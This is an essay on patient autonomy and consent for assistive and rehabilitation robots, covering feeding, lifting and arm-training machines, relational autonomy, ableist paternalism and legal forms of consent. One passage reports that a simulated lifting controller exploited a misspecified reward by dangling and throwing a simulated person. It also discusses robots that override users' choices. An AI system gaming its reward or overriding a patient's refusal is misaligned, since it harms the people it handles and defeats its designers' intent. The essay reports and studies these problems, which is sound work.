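# Patient autonomy and consent in assistive and rehabilitation robots

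## Robots that handle patients, and the ethical terms needed to judge them

Assistive and rehabilitation robots help people who are ill, disabled or old to move, eat, wash, dress or exercise. Many do this by holding or moving the person's body. A nurse or physiotherapist who does the same needs the patient's permission, has to stop when the patient withdraws it, and is accountable for any harm. Medical ethicists developed these duties for human caregivers, and applying them to a machine takes some care. Whether a caregiver's touch remains acceptable depends largely on what the caregiver notices and how quickly they respond, and engineers have to provide a substitute for both.

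*The Three Laws of Neurorobotics* (Iosa, Morone and colleagues, 2016) dates the first robots for neurological rehabilitation to the 1980s. A rehabilitation robot moves or supports part of the body so that a patient can practise a lost movement. A physically assistive robot does or helps with a bodily task such as feeding or washing. A socially assistive robot applies no force and helps by talking, prompting or keeping company. Each type can have more or less robot independence, meaning how much the robot does without a human command. Engineers usually call this the robot's "autonomy", which can be confused with the patient's autonomy.

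### What the machines do to a body

Morone, Pirrera and colleagues (2022), in *Ethics and Automated Systems in the Health Domain*, classify rehabilitation robots by what they train (balance, legs or arms) and by how they attach to the body. An end-effector machine holds the far end of the limb and lets the other joints follow. Gait trainers of this type support part of the patient's weight in a harness while motors move two footplates through the path of a step. An exoskeleton is strapped along the limb at several points and turns the joints directly. The best-known example is the Lokomat, a walking trainer from the Swiss firm Hocoma. Arm trainers come in both forms. The type of attachment affects how easily a patient can get out. A patient can let go of a handle unless the therapist has strapped the hand to it, as a weak hand often requires. Someone with one good arm may be unable to undo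 an exoskeleton.

Iosa and colleagues would not call some of these devices robots. They class a gait trainer that keeps to the settings a physiotherapist fixed at the start as an electromechanical device, but count the Lokomat as a robot because its sensors let it adapt its force to the patient's performance. Clinics have used both kinds of machine for years, though Morone and colleagues still describe rehabilitation and assistance robots as a niche.

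Among physically assistive robots, feeding arms are the closest to everyday use. Obi, a table-top arm that scoops food from a bowl and carries it to the mouth, is on sale. *Kiri-Spoon* (2025) reports a test of a new utensil on Obi with people who need help eating at The Virginia Home, a residence for disabled adults. More capable feeding systems are still in trials. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) mentions a five-day home deployment of one such system, FEAST, with two community researchers. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports that a Cornell roboticist at a Seoul forum in October 2026 presented a feeding robot that had spent a month in a home.

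Robotic washing and dressing remain research problems. *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing* (2026) cites a bed-bath prototype from 2010, and engineers are still working out how to copy a human carer's strokes. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Embodiment Meets Environment* that most systems for feeding, grooming, dressing and bathing depend on a particular room and robot, and need extensive manual reconfiguration for any other room or robot.

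Care workers want to hand over lifting more than any other task. Between 2006 and 2015, Japanese laboratories showed several robots that could carry a person from bed to chair, but a caregiver had to help, for instance by lifting the legs. In November 2026, *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) reported the first bed-to-wheelchair transfer by a humanoid without human intervention. The robot, AIREC, lifted a medical mannequin that was 155 cm tall but weighed only 15 kg. It sometimes failed when it repeated the same motion, and its shoulder motors can deliver 220 newton-metres of torque, while holding a 50 kg person would take about 375. *人形机器人展“武艺” 护理机器人亮“绝活”* (北京日报 [Beijing Daily], 2026) describes a two-armed machine lifting a grown man at a retirement community. The machine can carry up to 90 kg, though its maker still calls it a prototype. Other Chinese firms are testing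 transfer and care robots in nursing homes, according to *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅* (APPSO, 2026).

General-purpose humanoids have begun to arrive in places where patients live, mostly for work that does not involve touching anyone. A Japanese operator of senior homes has been testing one called cinnamon since July 2026 to assist its staff, according to a company press release (APOC Wire, 2026, *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model*). The robotics company 1X plans to deliver its household humanoid, NEO, to its first private customers by the end of 2026 (heise, *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*). NEO costs $20,000 (Merritt, 2026, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*) and still needs human help with the chores. For now, patients at home are most likely to meet a simpler robot. *A robot is helping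 an ailing couple stay in their home* (ABC News, 2026) describes a wheeled machine that rolls into a New Hampshire living room several times a day and plays a recorded-sounding, yes-or-no question asking Brian Marquis, who has dementia, if he wants to exercise now. According to the same report, humanoids are far from useful in most homes and dangerous to frail people if they fall over.

### The people around the robot

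Rosa is an invented patient. She is 74 and lives with her daughter. A stroke has left her with a weak arm and a patchy memory, and she trains on an arm robot that guides her hand towards targets on a screen.

Rosa's therapist chooses the exercise, sets the forces and does up the straps. Her daughter, the family caregiver, brings her to the sessions, lives with the results and often speaks for her. The manufacturer decided beforehand what the machine can sense and under what conditions it stops. Some robots also have a remote operator. According to 1X's *NEO* product page, a company "Expert" can supervise the robot from a distance, at scheduled times, when it faces a task it has not learned. If such a robot ever helps Rosa dress, someone she has never met may decide how it handles her.

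Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, note that clinicians may ask for detailed data while residents want strict limits on recording, and that staff may value automation that saves time while families want human contact. They add that robots are usually meant to benefit older people, who don't always operate them. The person whose body the robot moves may therefore have no controls within reach.

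The Korea Daily's report suggests that care workers and older people can want very different things from robots. Researchers at Kyung Hee University surveyed 115 nursing-home workers, who rated moving and transferring people as their heaviest burden, at 72.3 points out of 100. When the same institute asked 104 people over 65 about their worries, 31.7% picked robots touching their body, second only to the fear that the machines would be hard to use. But the wishes of carers and patients don't always conflict. Participants in the workshops behind *Facilitating the Emergence of Assistive Robots to Support Frailty* (2025) welcomed the idea of a toileting robot, because the task makes both carer and patient uncomfortable. Henry Evans, whom a stroke left mute and quadriplegic, wrote that for severely disabled people "robots are the best hope for significant independence" (quoted by Miller and colleagues).

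### The ethical terms

Autonomy means governing one's own life and body. Some philosophers hold a view called relational autonomy, in which people do this through supportive relationships rather than apart from them. Consent is permission that makes otherwise wrongful contact acceptable, provided the person gives it freely, has the relevant information and is able to decide. The law recognises more than one form of consent.

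Capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. AAPM&R, the American academy of rehabilitation physicians, distinguishes capacity from competence in its ethics guide. In the United States, only a judge can determine competence. A clinician judges capacity by asking whether the patient understands the information, appreciates the consequences of each choice, and reasons towards a decision. Pain, lost sleep and sedatives can temporarily reduce capacity, so a patient may be able to decide about arm treatment in the morning but not that night. AAPM&R therefore tells clinicians to reassess capacity periodically.

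A person who lacks capacity can still assent, by showing willingness, such as holding out an arm, or dissent, by showing unwillingness, such as turning the head from a spoon. A refusal is any word, gesture or movement by which a patient declines or ends a contact. Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. An override is an instruction from somebody else that a robot follows against the patient's expressed wish.

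Clinicians usually judge such matters by four principles that the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published in 1979. Respect for autonomy requires them to let patients who are able to make their own decisions do so. Beneficence requires them to do good, for instance by offering Rosa the training that might bring back her reach. Non-maleficence requires them not to cause harm, such as a strained shoulder. A strained shoulder is an example of an adverse event, meaning a harm or unwanted symptom during a treatment. Justice requires fair treatment, including fair access to scarce machines and therapists' time.

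None of the four principles automatically overrides the others, and in rehabilitation the conflict is usually between beneficence and autonomy. AAPM&R recounts the case of a 23-year-old man, paralysed from the neck down, who decided on a rehabilitation unit that he would rather die than live that way. After long discussions with him, his family and psychiatrists, the team concluded that he had the capacity to stop his treatment, and he died two months later in a nursing home. Staff who believed that he could have had a good life still had to let him refuse. The team needed those discussions to be sure that the refusal was his own, whereas a robot in the middle of an exercise has perhaps a second to judge a refusal.

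### When a machine replaces a hand

A therapist moving Rosa's arm feels it stiffen, sees her wince and stops without being told to. A robot stops only if someone has given it a sensor that detects the stiffening or the wince and programmed it to stop in response.

In a simple arm robot, the motors pull the hand towards a planned path with a force F = k(p − x), where x is the hand's actual position, p is its planned position and k is the stiffness set by the engineers or the therapist. Suppose Rosa pulls her hand 5 cm off the path. At a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, the robot pushes back with 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10 kg sack. At 200 newtons per metre, it pushes back with 10 newtons. Iosa and colleagues favour low stiffness because patients need to make errors to relearn a movement, and because a yielding machine may be less dangerous. But the formula doesn't include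 why the hand left the path, so the robot responds to a 5 cm deviation with the same force whether the cause was weakness, a spasm or a change of mind.

Software that learns by trial and error can go wrong in a less obvious way. Miller and colleagues trained AIREC's control program in simulation, using a numerical reward to score each attempt. One comparison version received its transport reward simply for bringing a simulated person closer to a distant wheelchair. In one training run, the robot ended up carrying the person upside down by the ankles, and in two others it threw the person through the air. The researchers fixed this by giving the reward only while the robot's arms stayed close to the person's body. To prepare the robot for tremors and spasms, they also applied random forces of 300 to 500 newtons to the simulated person's chest. The program learned to hold the person more tightly,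 although it received no reward specifically for doing so. That is the right response to a spasm, but a frightened patient who shoves the robot in order to be put down would produce much the same force, and a program trained this way would probably grip harder.

The physical AIREC replayed a stored motion, so it did not respond to the mannequin it lifted either. It had an automatic stop for when its own balance was at risk. Miller and colleagues call touch sensing over the whole body "imperative" for future versions.

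Feeding robots show how the missing perception can be built in. *WAFFLE* (2025) compares three rules for when to bring the next bite: at fixed intervals, when the mouth opens, or when a learned model predicts the right moment from wearable sensor data. With the third, the user also sets a threshold that makes the robot more or less forward. This gives the person eating a modest say over the rule. However, the training data came from 14 people without motor impairments, and only two people with impairments took part in the final test. Wu and colleagues describe it as a general problem that the people who most need such robots appear least in the data.

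Wu and colleagues also show how a designer ranks one rule above another. Their software never breaks its "hard" constraints, which cover collisions, joint limits and a minimum distance from people. It follows "soft" constraints, including the user's preferences, when it can, but may relax them. That seems sensible for a preference such as not having the television blocked. A refusal would need to be a hard constraint, and someone has to decide to make it one.

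The therapist could fill these gaps by watching, but part of the economic case for rehabilitation robots is that the therapist doesn't have to watch. Iosa and colleagues cite one estimate that a physiotherapist could run up to four robots at once, and another that robot therapy costs about 41% of the usual amount, assuming the therapist is there mainly at the start and end. They also report a finding that anxiety was linked to worse results in robot therapy but not in conventional therapy. This is thin evidence that a reassuring person in the room helps, but it is a reason not to treat the therapist's attention as mere overhead.

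For Rosa, the difference between a human hand and a machine matters most at four moments. Before the first session, she agrees to the training, but she may not remember what the therapist told her. During a session, she pushes back against the robot, and it matters whether the robot treats this as weakness in her arm or as a refusal. Later she winces, though the exercise may be doing her good. Then her daughter, who has seen her give up too early before, says to carry on.

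## What it means for a robot to respect autonomy

Rosa's autonomy is at stake at all four of those moments, but writers on assistive robots use the word in at least three senses. The first is deciding what happens, as when Rosa chooses whether to eat, what and when. The second is doing things oneself, as when she lifts the spoon with her own arm. The third is not depending on others, as when she can have lunch without waiting for her daughter to come home. *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era* (Li, 2022) combines the first two, describing autonomous people as those who make their own decisions and carry them out to reach their goals.

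Autonomy in the ethical sense is closest to deciding for oneself, which is different from doing things oneself or needing nobody's help. The three usually go together in a healthy adult, so people rarely need to distinguish them. But a man whose valet dresses him decides what he wears, even though he does none of the buttoning and depends on the valet every morning, and nobody worries about his autonomy. A hospital patient who feeds herself whatever arrives on the tray does the work but decides almost nothing. Doing things oneself and needing nobody's help matter a great deal to many disabled people, but a robot can provide either one while ignoring what its user wants.

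Li quotes a caregiver at a nursing home in Suzhou, where a company tested a robot that dealt with residents' urine and faeces. Residents had to lie still while the machine rubbed their skin, and the staff took the job back. Had the robot worked, residents would have needed less human help, but they would have had to stay in the position it required. Li also considers a robot that stops a resident from leaving the building, and suggests that it might enhance the autonomy of someone who can't make safe decisions while restricting their free choice. It seems clearer to say that such a robot protects the resident by overriding their choice.

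### Eating with a robot arm

A feeding robot from the University of Washington increases some kinds of autonomy and reduces others. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues) describes an arm that holds a fork and sits on a wheelchair or a hospital table. The person eating opens a web page on their phone, taps a piece of food on a live picture of the plate, and picks one of three outlines that the software proposes. The arm skewers the piece and waits for a signal before it brings the fork to the mouth. The user can pause the arm at any point, send it back or steer it directly.

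Five people with motor impairments, and one of two disabled "community researchers" who helped design the system, each used the robot to eat a meal in a cafeteria, office or conference room. They rated it above their human caregivers for letting them choose when to take the next bite and what it was, and for giving them a sense of independence. But a typical bite took from one to almost two and a half minutes, depending on the user, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. The research team had to step in at every meal, for instance to move the plate or restart the software. One man, who could already feed himself with his own technique, gave the robot usability ratings that amounted to an F.

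The community researcher, who could not feed himself because of a spinal cord injury, then ate ten meals with the robot over five days at home. An occupational therapist changed his rating on a standard scale from "dependent" to "supervision", meaning a caregiver only had to stand by. When poor light confused the camera, he didn't want the robot "nearing my eyes" by itself, so he worked out a resting position from which he could bring the fork to his mouth with a single button. He told the researchers, "It'll take me 3 times as long, but I'm not going to be frustrated."

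The robot gave him more say over each bite, and he needed less help at the table. But he depended on people who could set up and calibrate the arm, as well as on someone to cut his food, and he expected his caregivers to offer to feed him instead if this took too long. His caregivers also said the robot limited what he could eat. He was feeding himself only if steering a machine counts as doing so. The project's other community researcher, who died before the home trial, thought it did: "it would be me feeding me".

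### Does a more independent robot leave its user with less control?

*Relational autonomy with robots* (Vallès-Peris, Barrué and Alenyà, 2026) describes two common views in the literature of how a robot's independence affects human autonomy. The first, which it attributes to Floridi and Cowls, is that the two trade off, because every decision passed to the robot is one the person no longer makes. The second, which it attributes to the philosopher Paul Formosa, is that a more independent robot can add to a person's autonomy by making more valuable goals reachable, increasing what the person can do, and allowing more authentic choices.

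*Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) includes a case that supports the second claim. One participant in this feeding study had access to a robot arm with no automation, and said that picking up one piece of fruit and bringing it to his mouth took him about 45 minutes. Complete control over every joint would have left him unable to finish a meal. With the partly automated arm tested in the study, the same task took a minute and a half on average.

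Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared four modes of a feeding robot with ten people with mobility impairments, and showed videos of the modes to eight more online. In the mode that gave the robot the least independence, the user chose how the fork should pierce the fruit, at what angle it should reach the mouth, and when. Each of the other modes automated one of these choices. The ratings showed no significant preference between modes, although ten people were too few to detect anything but a large one. Participants found the mode with the most choices more effort than a fully automatic version, but they would still have used it. They would tolerate the arm failing to pick up food about 30% of the time, and failing to deliver it properly about 25% of the time. Perhaps few people care how the fork pierces the fruit. One participant wanted to give a single command and leave everything else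 to the robot, except its speed.

People may still want to control a robot themselves when automation would save them effort. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) reports an earlier study in which people with spinal cord injuries compared manual control of a robot with full automation over three weeks. Automation took significantly less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher for manual control. In *Beyond Omakase* (2025), a study of robots that guide blind people, all the participants wanted to be able to step in with commands.

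In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) distinguished whether a robot acts by itself from whether an outsider controls it, which the trade-off claim treats as the same thing. They asked 21 people to imagine four versions of a household robot: one the user drove by remote control, one the user taught by demonstration, one that ran on the manufacturer's program, and one that a hired professional drove from a distance. Participants rated their sense of agency, the feeling of control over one's actions and their consequences, on a five-point scale.

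Compared with driving the robot oneself, the statistical model put the rating 0.87 points lower for a robot that the user had taught to act by itself, 2.00 lower for one with a remote operator, and about 1.9 lower for one on the manufacturer's program. The last figure adds 0.87 for the robot acting by itself to 2.00 for an outsider's involvement, then subtracts the 0.98 that the model added back where both applied. When an outsider was in charge, it made little difference to the rating whether that was a person at the controls or a company that had written the program.

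The participants were all aged 18 to 34, 18 were women, and none used the robot. The version that learned from the user also had a controller that let the user take over, which may explain part of its good score. Still, the result suggests that the trade-off claim is wrong about the source of the loss. A robot that acts by itself takes away much less autonomy when it follows its user's instructions than when it follows somebody else's. Participants also wanted more control when mistakes would be serious, as in preparing a snack for a child with allergies, so they would probably want a good deal of control over a machine that handles their body.

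Disabled people who tried a real robot expressed similar views. *User Acceptance of a Home Robotic Assistant for Individuals With Physical Disabilities* (Sørensen et al., 2025) describes a trial in which nine wheelchair users aged 27 to 78 used a humanoid in a simulated home for tasks such as fetching drinks and picking objects up off the floor. Participants preferred automatic operation for most tasks, although in this trial a human operator stood in for the software. They accepted remote control, if it was disclosed, for emergencies and for tasks the robot hadn't learned, and several wanted a signal when an operator connected. Seven of the nine expected the robot to give them more freedom, mainly because they would no longer have to wait for someone. One woman said that having assistants always in the house made her feel as if she were "at work". Participants did not want the robot for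 personal care, so these results may not apply to washing or dressing.

Some designers now let users shape the commands they give a robot. According to *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, the feeding system FEAST lets users invent their own gestures for controlling it, and its designers first asked 21 disabled people what they needed. The same paper mentions VoicePilot, which 11 older adults used to direct an Obi feeding arm by speech.

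Evidence from long-term use is scarce. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) notes that researchers have put relatively few such systems into homes for repeated use. There is also a problem with what the studies measure. *Control Without Control* (2026) criticises the usual scale, from direct steering to full robot independence, for leaving out how users can feel in control when they aren't giving commands. The criticism is fair, but users can also feel in control without having it. A designer could strengthen the feeling with a friendly voice and frequent confirmations while giving the user no way to change the options on the menu.

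### The Nyam study in Barcelona

Nyam is an Obi arm to which engineers added a depth camera, a loudspeaker and a screen with a face. They tested it at Parc Sanitari Pere Virgili, a public hospital in Barcelona for geriatric and palliative care, where about half the patients need help eating. Vallès-Peris and colleagues studied the trial as ethnographers, watching what people did in the ward and talking to them about it. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the robot.

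Nine patients, three women and six men aged 52 to 86, took part. All had severe difficulty moving their upper bodies but could press a button. Each had an afternoon snack with Nyam on five consecutive days, making 45 meals. Three patients used each control mode, and nobody tried more than one:

- Button: the patient pressed a button to make the arm fetch and offer food.
- Gesture: the camera tracked the patient's face. Looking at the robot started the scoop, and opening the mouth brought the spoon.
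- Speech: this worked like the gesture mode, but if the patient paused for too long the robot told them to keep eating. It could repeat the prompt while moving from side to side, and finally announce that it was coming closer.

The hospital team excluded patients who had dementia or delirium, were barely conscious or were in their last days. They also excluded people with "dysphasia", a language disorder, though this may be a misprint for "dysphagia", difficulty in swallowing, which one would expect as an exclusion in a feeding trial. According to the engineers' account (Barrué, Suárez and colleagues, 2024, in *NYAM*), patients also had to show "a high level of cooperation", so anyone inclined to refuse the robot was unlikely to be in the study.

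The ethnographers interviewed each patient and observed one of their meals, on the fourth or fifth day. They also had the robot's logs and records showing no coughing, vomiting, food entering the airway or fever. Meals took about the same time and had a similar pace in all three modes, although three patients per mode is too few to rule out a difference. In the speech mode, Barrué and colleagues counted prompts at 57 of 261 spoonfuls, and 39 of those prompts were with one patient. They saw patients lose track of the meal because of the television, but also because visitors or roommates were talking to them. Someone who delays a spoonful to talk to a visitor has made a decision. Nyam's software couldn't distinguish this from a lapse of attention, and the engineers think it should be able to.

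The patients had little say over most other parts of the sessions. The arm couldn't manage custard, jelly or rice pudding, so the first patients had non-fat yoghurt, and later ones had ordinary yoghurt or a chocolate dessert of the same brand. Before each snack, the roboticist calibrated the arm in the patient's room, which took about 20 minutes and sometimes as long as 45. Patients could not decide how long a session lasted or how many people came. On some days more than seven people stood in a small shared room with the television on and the roommate complaining. Patients could choose between bed and chair, and some asked staff to make the arm faster. Eating between half and three quarters of a yoghurt took at least ten minutes. Some patients got tired and stopped, and the arm couldn't scoop up the last quarter properly.

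One patient, Miguel (not his real name), could move only his head and one hand. He asked for custard and got yoghurt, but he was delighted with it and made funny faces at the eyes on the robot's screen.

In interviews, the patients were very positive about their autonomy and well-being. Vallès-Peris and colleagues explain this mainly by the company and attention that came with the robot. A roboticist and a nursing assistant attended every meal, checked the spoon and adjusted the arm. Grandchildren who didn't usually visit came to see the robot, other relatives made video calls, and some roommates asked to join the study. Journalists and hospital managers took an interest. An 83-year-old man said, "It's good that they count on me to do things like this." An 86-year-old woman, asked whether she would like to go on eating with the robot, answered "Yes, with many people" and explained that she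 meant the people who came with it.

### Autonomy, or gratitude and novelty?

These answers are good evidence that the patients enjoyed the trial, but much weaker evidence that it increased their autonomy. They controlled when each spoonful came, and Barrué and colleagues report that they appreciated this, but they didn't choose the food. At least three members of staff attended a snack that one nursing assistant could have given, so the patients were hardly less dependent on others. The interviewers asked specifically how the robot had helped their autonomy, and because its engineer came to the room every day, it would have been ungracious to say that it hadn't. Some of the novelty may have worn off over each patient's five days, but probably not much in a palliative ward where some patients spent most days alone.

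Vallès-Peris and colleagues acknowledge the Hawthorne effect, in which people behave or answer differently because researchers are paying attention to them. They argue that the robot brought about some of this attention, so an account of its effects should include it. That seems right for well-being but less convincing for autonomy. A visiting choir would also have filled the room and cheered people up, but nobody would say it had helped them govern their lives. The remark most relevant to autonomy came from the 83-year-old, who was glad to have found "a good option for the future", since an option is something a person can choose or turn down. A better test would leave Nyam on the ward for months without its attendants, let patients choose between the robot and a person at each meal, and count how often they chose each.

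### Relational autonomy and care ethics

The ethnographers base their interpretation on relational autonomy, which treats dependence on other people as a normal part of life, not a failing. One Nyam patient, aged 74, could not lift even a half-full bottle of water. He was calm about this, and what mattered to him was the comfort of the person feeding him. Vallès-Peris and colleagues conclude that such a patient's life depends less on self-confidence than on confidence in the people and equipment around him. They extend the idea to machines by crediting Nyam with a capacity for "heteronomy", meaning it can connect with the many people and things involved in a patient's care.

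The idea also works without the extension. Suppose Rosa has forgotten what her therapist said about the arm robot. Her daughter reminds her, they talk it over, and Rosa decides to go. The decision is still Rosa's even though she needed help to reach it.

Relational autonomy draws on care ethics, which starts from people's needs and the relationships that meet them instead of from independent individuals and their rights. In *Moral Boundaries* (1993), the political theorist Joan Tronto says that a good carer notices a need, takes responsibility for it, meets it competently, and pays attention to how the other person responds. The robot ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe has turned these four qualities into a method for designing care robots. The designer looks at a particular practice, such as lifting patients on a particular ward, and asks how a robot would change each quality. Paying attention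 to the person's response is the hardest of the four for current machines, as AIREC's replayed lift shows.

According to Li, Van Wynsberghe argues that robots that help with daily activities can promote people's autonomy and independence. Tamir (2025), in *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots*, cites her view that some people may keep their dignity better with a neutral machine than with a human carer, but adds that this may not hold for people who are lonely. Tamir thinks care ethics is not enough for humanoid care robots, partly because these robots gain people's trust by seeming human, and proposes a separate "ethics of techno-care".

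A more basic worry is that these theories can excuse ignoring what a person says. If Rosa refuses and the others carry on, then on the ordinary view they have violated her autonomy, whatever good comes of it. But someone who believes that autonomy lies in a network of relationships can say that her refusal came from fear or a bad day, that her family and therapist know what she really cares about, and that the network is working well. The Nyam study contains a mild case of this. Miguel's request for custard changed nothing about his snack, yet the analysis counts the trial as strengthening patients' autonomy.

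Defenders can answer that relational autonomy doesn't imply this. Vallès-Peris and colleagues themselves say that relationships can foster or constrain self-determination, depending on how they work in each situation. The theory then needs a way to tell support from pressure. A reasonable test is whether the relationship helps the person form and express their own answer, and whether that answer affects what happens. Rosa's daughter passes this test when she reminds her mother what the therapist said, but not if she answers for her while Rosa is still trying to speak.

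### How a robot can carry ableist paternalism

In *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*, Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024) examine decisions that people make long before a robot touches anyone. Ableism is prejudice and discrimination against disabled people. They consider paternalism ableist when it rests only on the mistaken assumption that disabled people need help, rescue or instruction because they are disabled. Ableist paternalism may be well meant, and it often involves giving unwanted help or dismissing what people say on the grounds that they don't know what they need.

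A robot has no such attitudes, so Ghosh and colleagues speak of "robot-mediated" paternalism and hold the human design process responsible. This paternalism occurs when a robot takes part in an action meant to benefit a user who doesn't know the aim or doesn't want it. The problem can lie in the aim, such as getting the user to eat healthily, or in how the robot pursues it, such as collecting data on the user's habits or alerting someone when the user lapses. A robotic wheelchair can also override its user's choice of where to go.

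Ghosh and colleagues' main example is María, a fictional older woman who lives alone. A stroke has affected her memory, vision and balance, and she refuses both a visiting nurse and a move to assisted living. Her son Matthew, who lives hours away, offers her a social robot that would monitor her health and send him alerts. She dislikes the idea. Imposing the robot on her would be paternalistic, and so would sending any alert without her consent, even if she had freely accepted the robot. Ghosh and colleagues recommend that mother and son decide together, but leave open what should happen if they can't agree.

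They look for the causes at three levels:

- Structural factors: the unequal power of funders, engineers, clinicians and disabled users.
- Design processes: how these groups settle what counts as a benefit, and what the robot will do to pursue it.
- Interaction: what the robot does to its user.

Bias at one level affects the next. A team that sees disability as a defect to repair may build what disability activists call a "disability dongle", a clever device that doesn't meet disabled people's needs. Ghosh and colleagues' example is the stair-climbing wheelchair, which is impressive but leaves the building as inaccessible as before. They planned a checklist of questions for designers rather than rules because they think health decisions depend too much on context for general recommendations.

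This workshop paper is theoretical and has no data on how often any of this happens. Its strength is identifying paternalism in robot settings that look merely technical. For example, caregivers using Nyam could adjust how long the robot waited before prompting a patient to eat. Patients could use the same settings screen, but if a nurse chose the delay without asking, the patient would be eating on the nurse's schedule.

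The account is less clear on when a worry about safety counts as ableist. Matthew's fear of a second stroke may be well founded, and Ghosh and colleagues accept that good care sometimes means overriding a person's decision, for example in dementia. It is also unclear whether rehabilitation can justify some paternalism for a limited time. Ghosh and colleagues also define robot-mediated paternalism very broadly. If Rosa agrees to arm training on Monday but has forgotten what it is for by Thursday, their definition implies that the robot is now treating her paternalistically, even though nobody has pressured her and the exercise hasn't changed.

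## What counts as consent to being touched by a robot

Suppose Rosa agrees on Monday to let a robot move her arm, but by Thursday she has forgotten what the training is for. Whether the robot may still move her arm depends on what she agreed to and how long that agreement lasts. Medicine has settled tests for whether a patient's consent is valid. The limits of that consent matter less with a human caregiver, who can ask again when unsure, than with a robot, which asks again only when its designer has decided it should.

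### Valid consent and its scope

Under the English Department of Health's *Reference guide to consent for examination or treatment* (2009), consent requires capacity, free choice and sufficient information, which for a robot would include its risks. According to the British Medical Association's *Consent and refusal by adults with decision-making capacity* (2024), doctors need consent from adults with capacity before any examination, treatment or intervention, so the rule covers minor physical contact as well as operations.

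Even valid consent permits only certain acts by certain people. In *Deconstructing consent in human-robot interaction*, Lintvedt (2022) asks "Consent from whom; how; and to what?" and quotes the legal scholar Roger Brownsword, who says a full account of consent must cover, among other things, its scope and how it is signalled.

Rosa's agreement to let a machine guide her hand doesn't obviously cover a brace against her shoulder, and it doesn't cover every machine or operator. If the robot normally runs its own program, a remote employee who takes over the controls is a new person handling her arm, perhaps while watching her through a camera. Some wheelchair users in Sørensen's trial wanted a signal when someone connected, but that isn't enough for bodily contact, because Rosa needs the chance to say no.

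How long consent lasts depends partly on the patient's memory. Someone with a good memory can reasonably agree to twelve sessions at once, so long as nothing important changes. But people can withdraw consent at any time, and Rosa can't withdraw a permission she has forgotten giving, so her therapist should ask at every session.

A software update can change how a robot behaves without changing how it looks. The nearest guidance is Medical Protection's *When should consent be taken?*, which advises doctors to confirm consent before a procedure and check for material changes since the patient first gave it. Recolouring the targets on Rosa's screen isn't a material change, but making the robot ten times stiffer is, because it would push her hand back towards the path with ten times the force.

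A robot that keeps learning from its patients changes continually. Its maker could set limits on its force, its speed and the parts of the body it touches, and Rosa could consent to anything within them. An update within those limits would need no new consent, but someone should still tell her about it, since she may feel the difference.

### Forms of consent in the law

*When Exceptions Are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019) borrows a more detailed vocabulary from the law of intentional torts, which are private wrongs for which the victim can claim damages. Battery, meaning harmful contact, is one of them. Consent can turn a battery into a boxing match, an example the paper takes from the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd. The paper's own examples come mostly from restaurants and streets, so the robot examples in this table are new.

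| Form of consent | What it means | Example with a care robot |
|---|---|---|
| Actual, express | The person is willing and says so. | Rosa tells a washing robot, "You can do my arm now." |
| Actual, inferred | The person is willing and shows it by what she does. | Rosa lays her forearm in the robot's cradle. |
| Apparent | The person isn't willing, but the other party reasonably believes that she is. | Rosa stretches out an arm for her glasses, and the robot starts to wash it. |
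| Presumed | The other party knows that the person hasn't agreed, but reasonably believes she would if asked. | Rosa trips, and a walking robot catches her round the waist. |
| Constructive | The law allows a minor, justified act even if the person objects. | A hospital robot holds a patient's arm to keep him out of a corridor with a chemical spill, though he tells it to let go. |
| Reluctant | The person goes along without really wanting to. | Rosa answers "I suppose so" to a wash and turns her face to the wall. |

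Care robots should rely on actual consent for all routine contact. Sarathy and colleagues define actual consent as a state of mind, so words and gestures are only evidence of it. A robot should require stronger evidence when a mistake would matter more. If Rosa rests her forearm in the cradle, that is good enough evidence that she consents to an arm exercise she has done many times, but poor evidence that she wants the robot to undress her.

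Apparent consent is less useful for a robot than for a nurse. In one example, a nurse takes the blood pressure of a patient who has never been to a doctor and, unknown to the nurse, hates being touched. The touch is still a wrong, but the nurse may escape liability because it was reasonable to believe the patient consented. A robot has a detector with an error rate instead of a belief. If its maker knows that the detector misreads one outstretched arm in twenty, the maker can expect unwanted contacts at about that rate in every home where the robot works, and these are hard to call honest mistakes. Apparent consent may help a court decide who is to blame afterwards, but nobody should design a robot to rely on it.

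Consent can be presumed in emergencies. Sarathy and colleagues give the example of a bystander who breaks a child's arm while pushing the child out of the way of traffic. They also accept presumed consent for tapping a stranger on the shoulder to ask for directions, but only because the contact is minor and customary. They leave open whether a robot should ever presume consent, and suggest that it might do so only for a few specially designed behaviours. Catching a falling patient seems a good candidate, but the therapist can ask Rosa in advance whether the robot may catch her. If she agrees, there is no need to presume her consent. Consent to being washed should never be presumed, because there is always time to ask.

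A care robot should never rely on constructive consent. Sarathy and colleagues illustrate this kind of consent with a police officer who makes a driver wait at the scene of an accident, and they note that it is controversial because it disregards what the person says. A robot lacks the officer's public authority and accountability for using it. If a patient must stay out of the corridor against his will, a member of staff should make that decision and take responsibility for it.

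Reluctant consent may be enough in law. Sarathy and colleagues describe a taxi passenger who says nothing while the driver takes a route through a district she associates with past trauma. They think the driver should notice her discomfort and consider another route, though it is unclear whether the law requires the driver to offer one. If a patient reluctantly agrees to be washed by a robot, the robot could offer to wait or to call a person instead. But it would need to detect the reluctance, and hearing it in a flat "I suppose so" is much harder than recognizing a "no".

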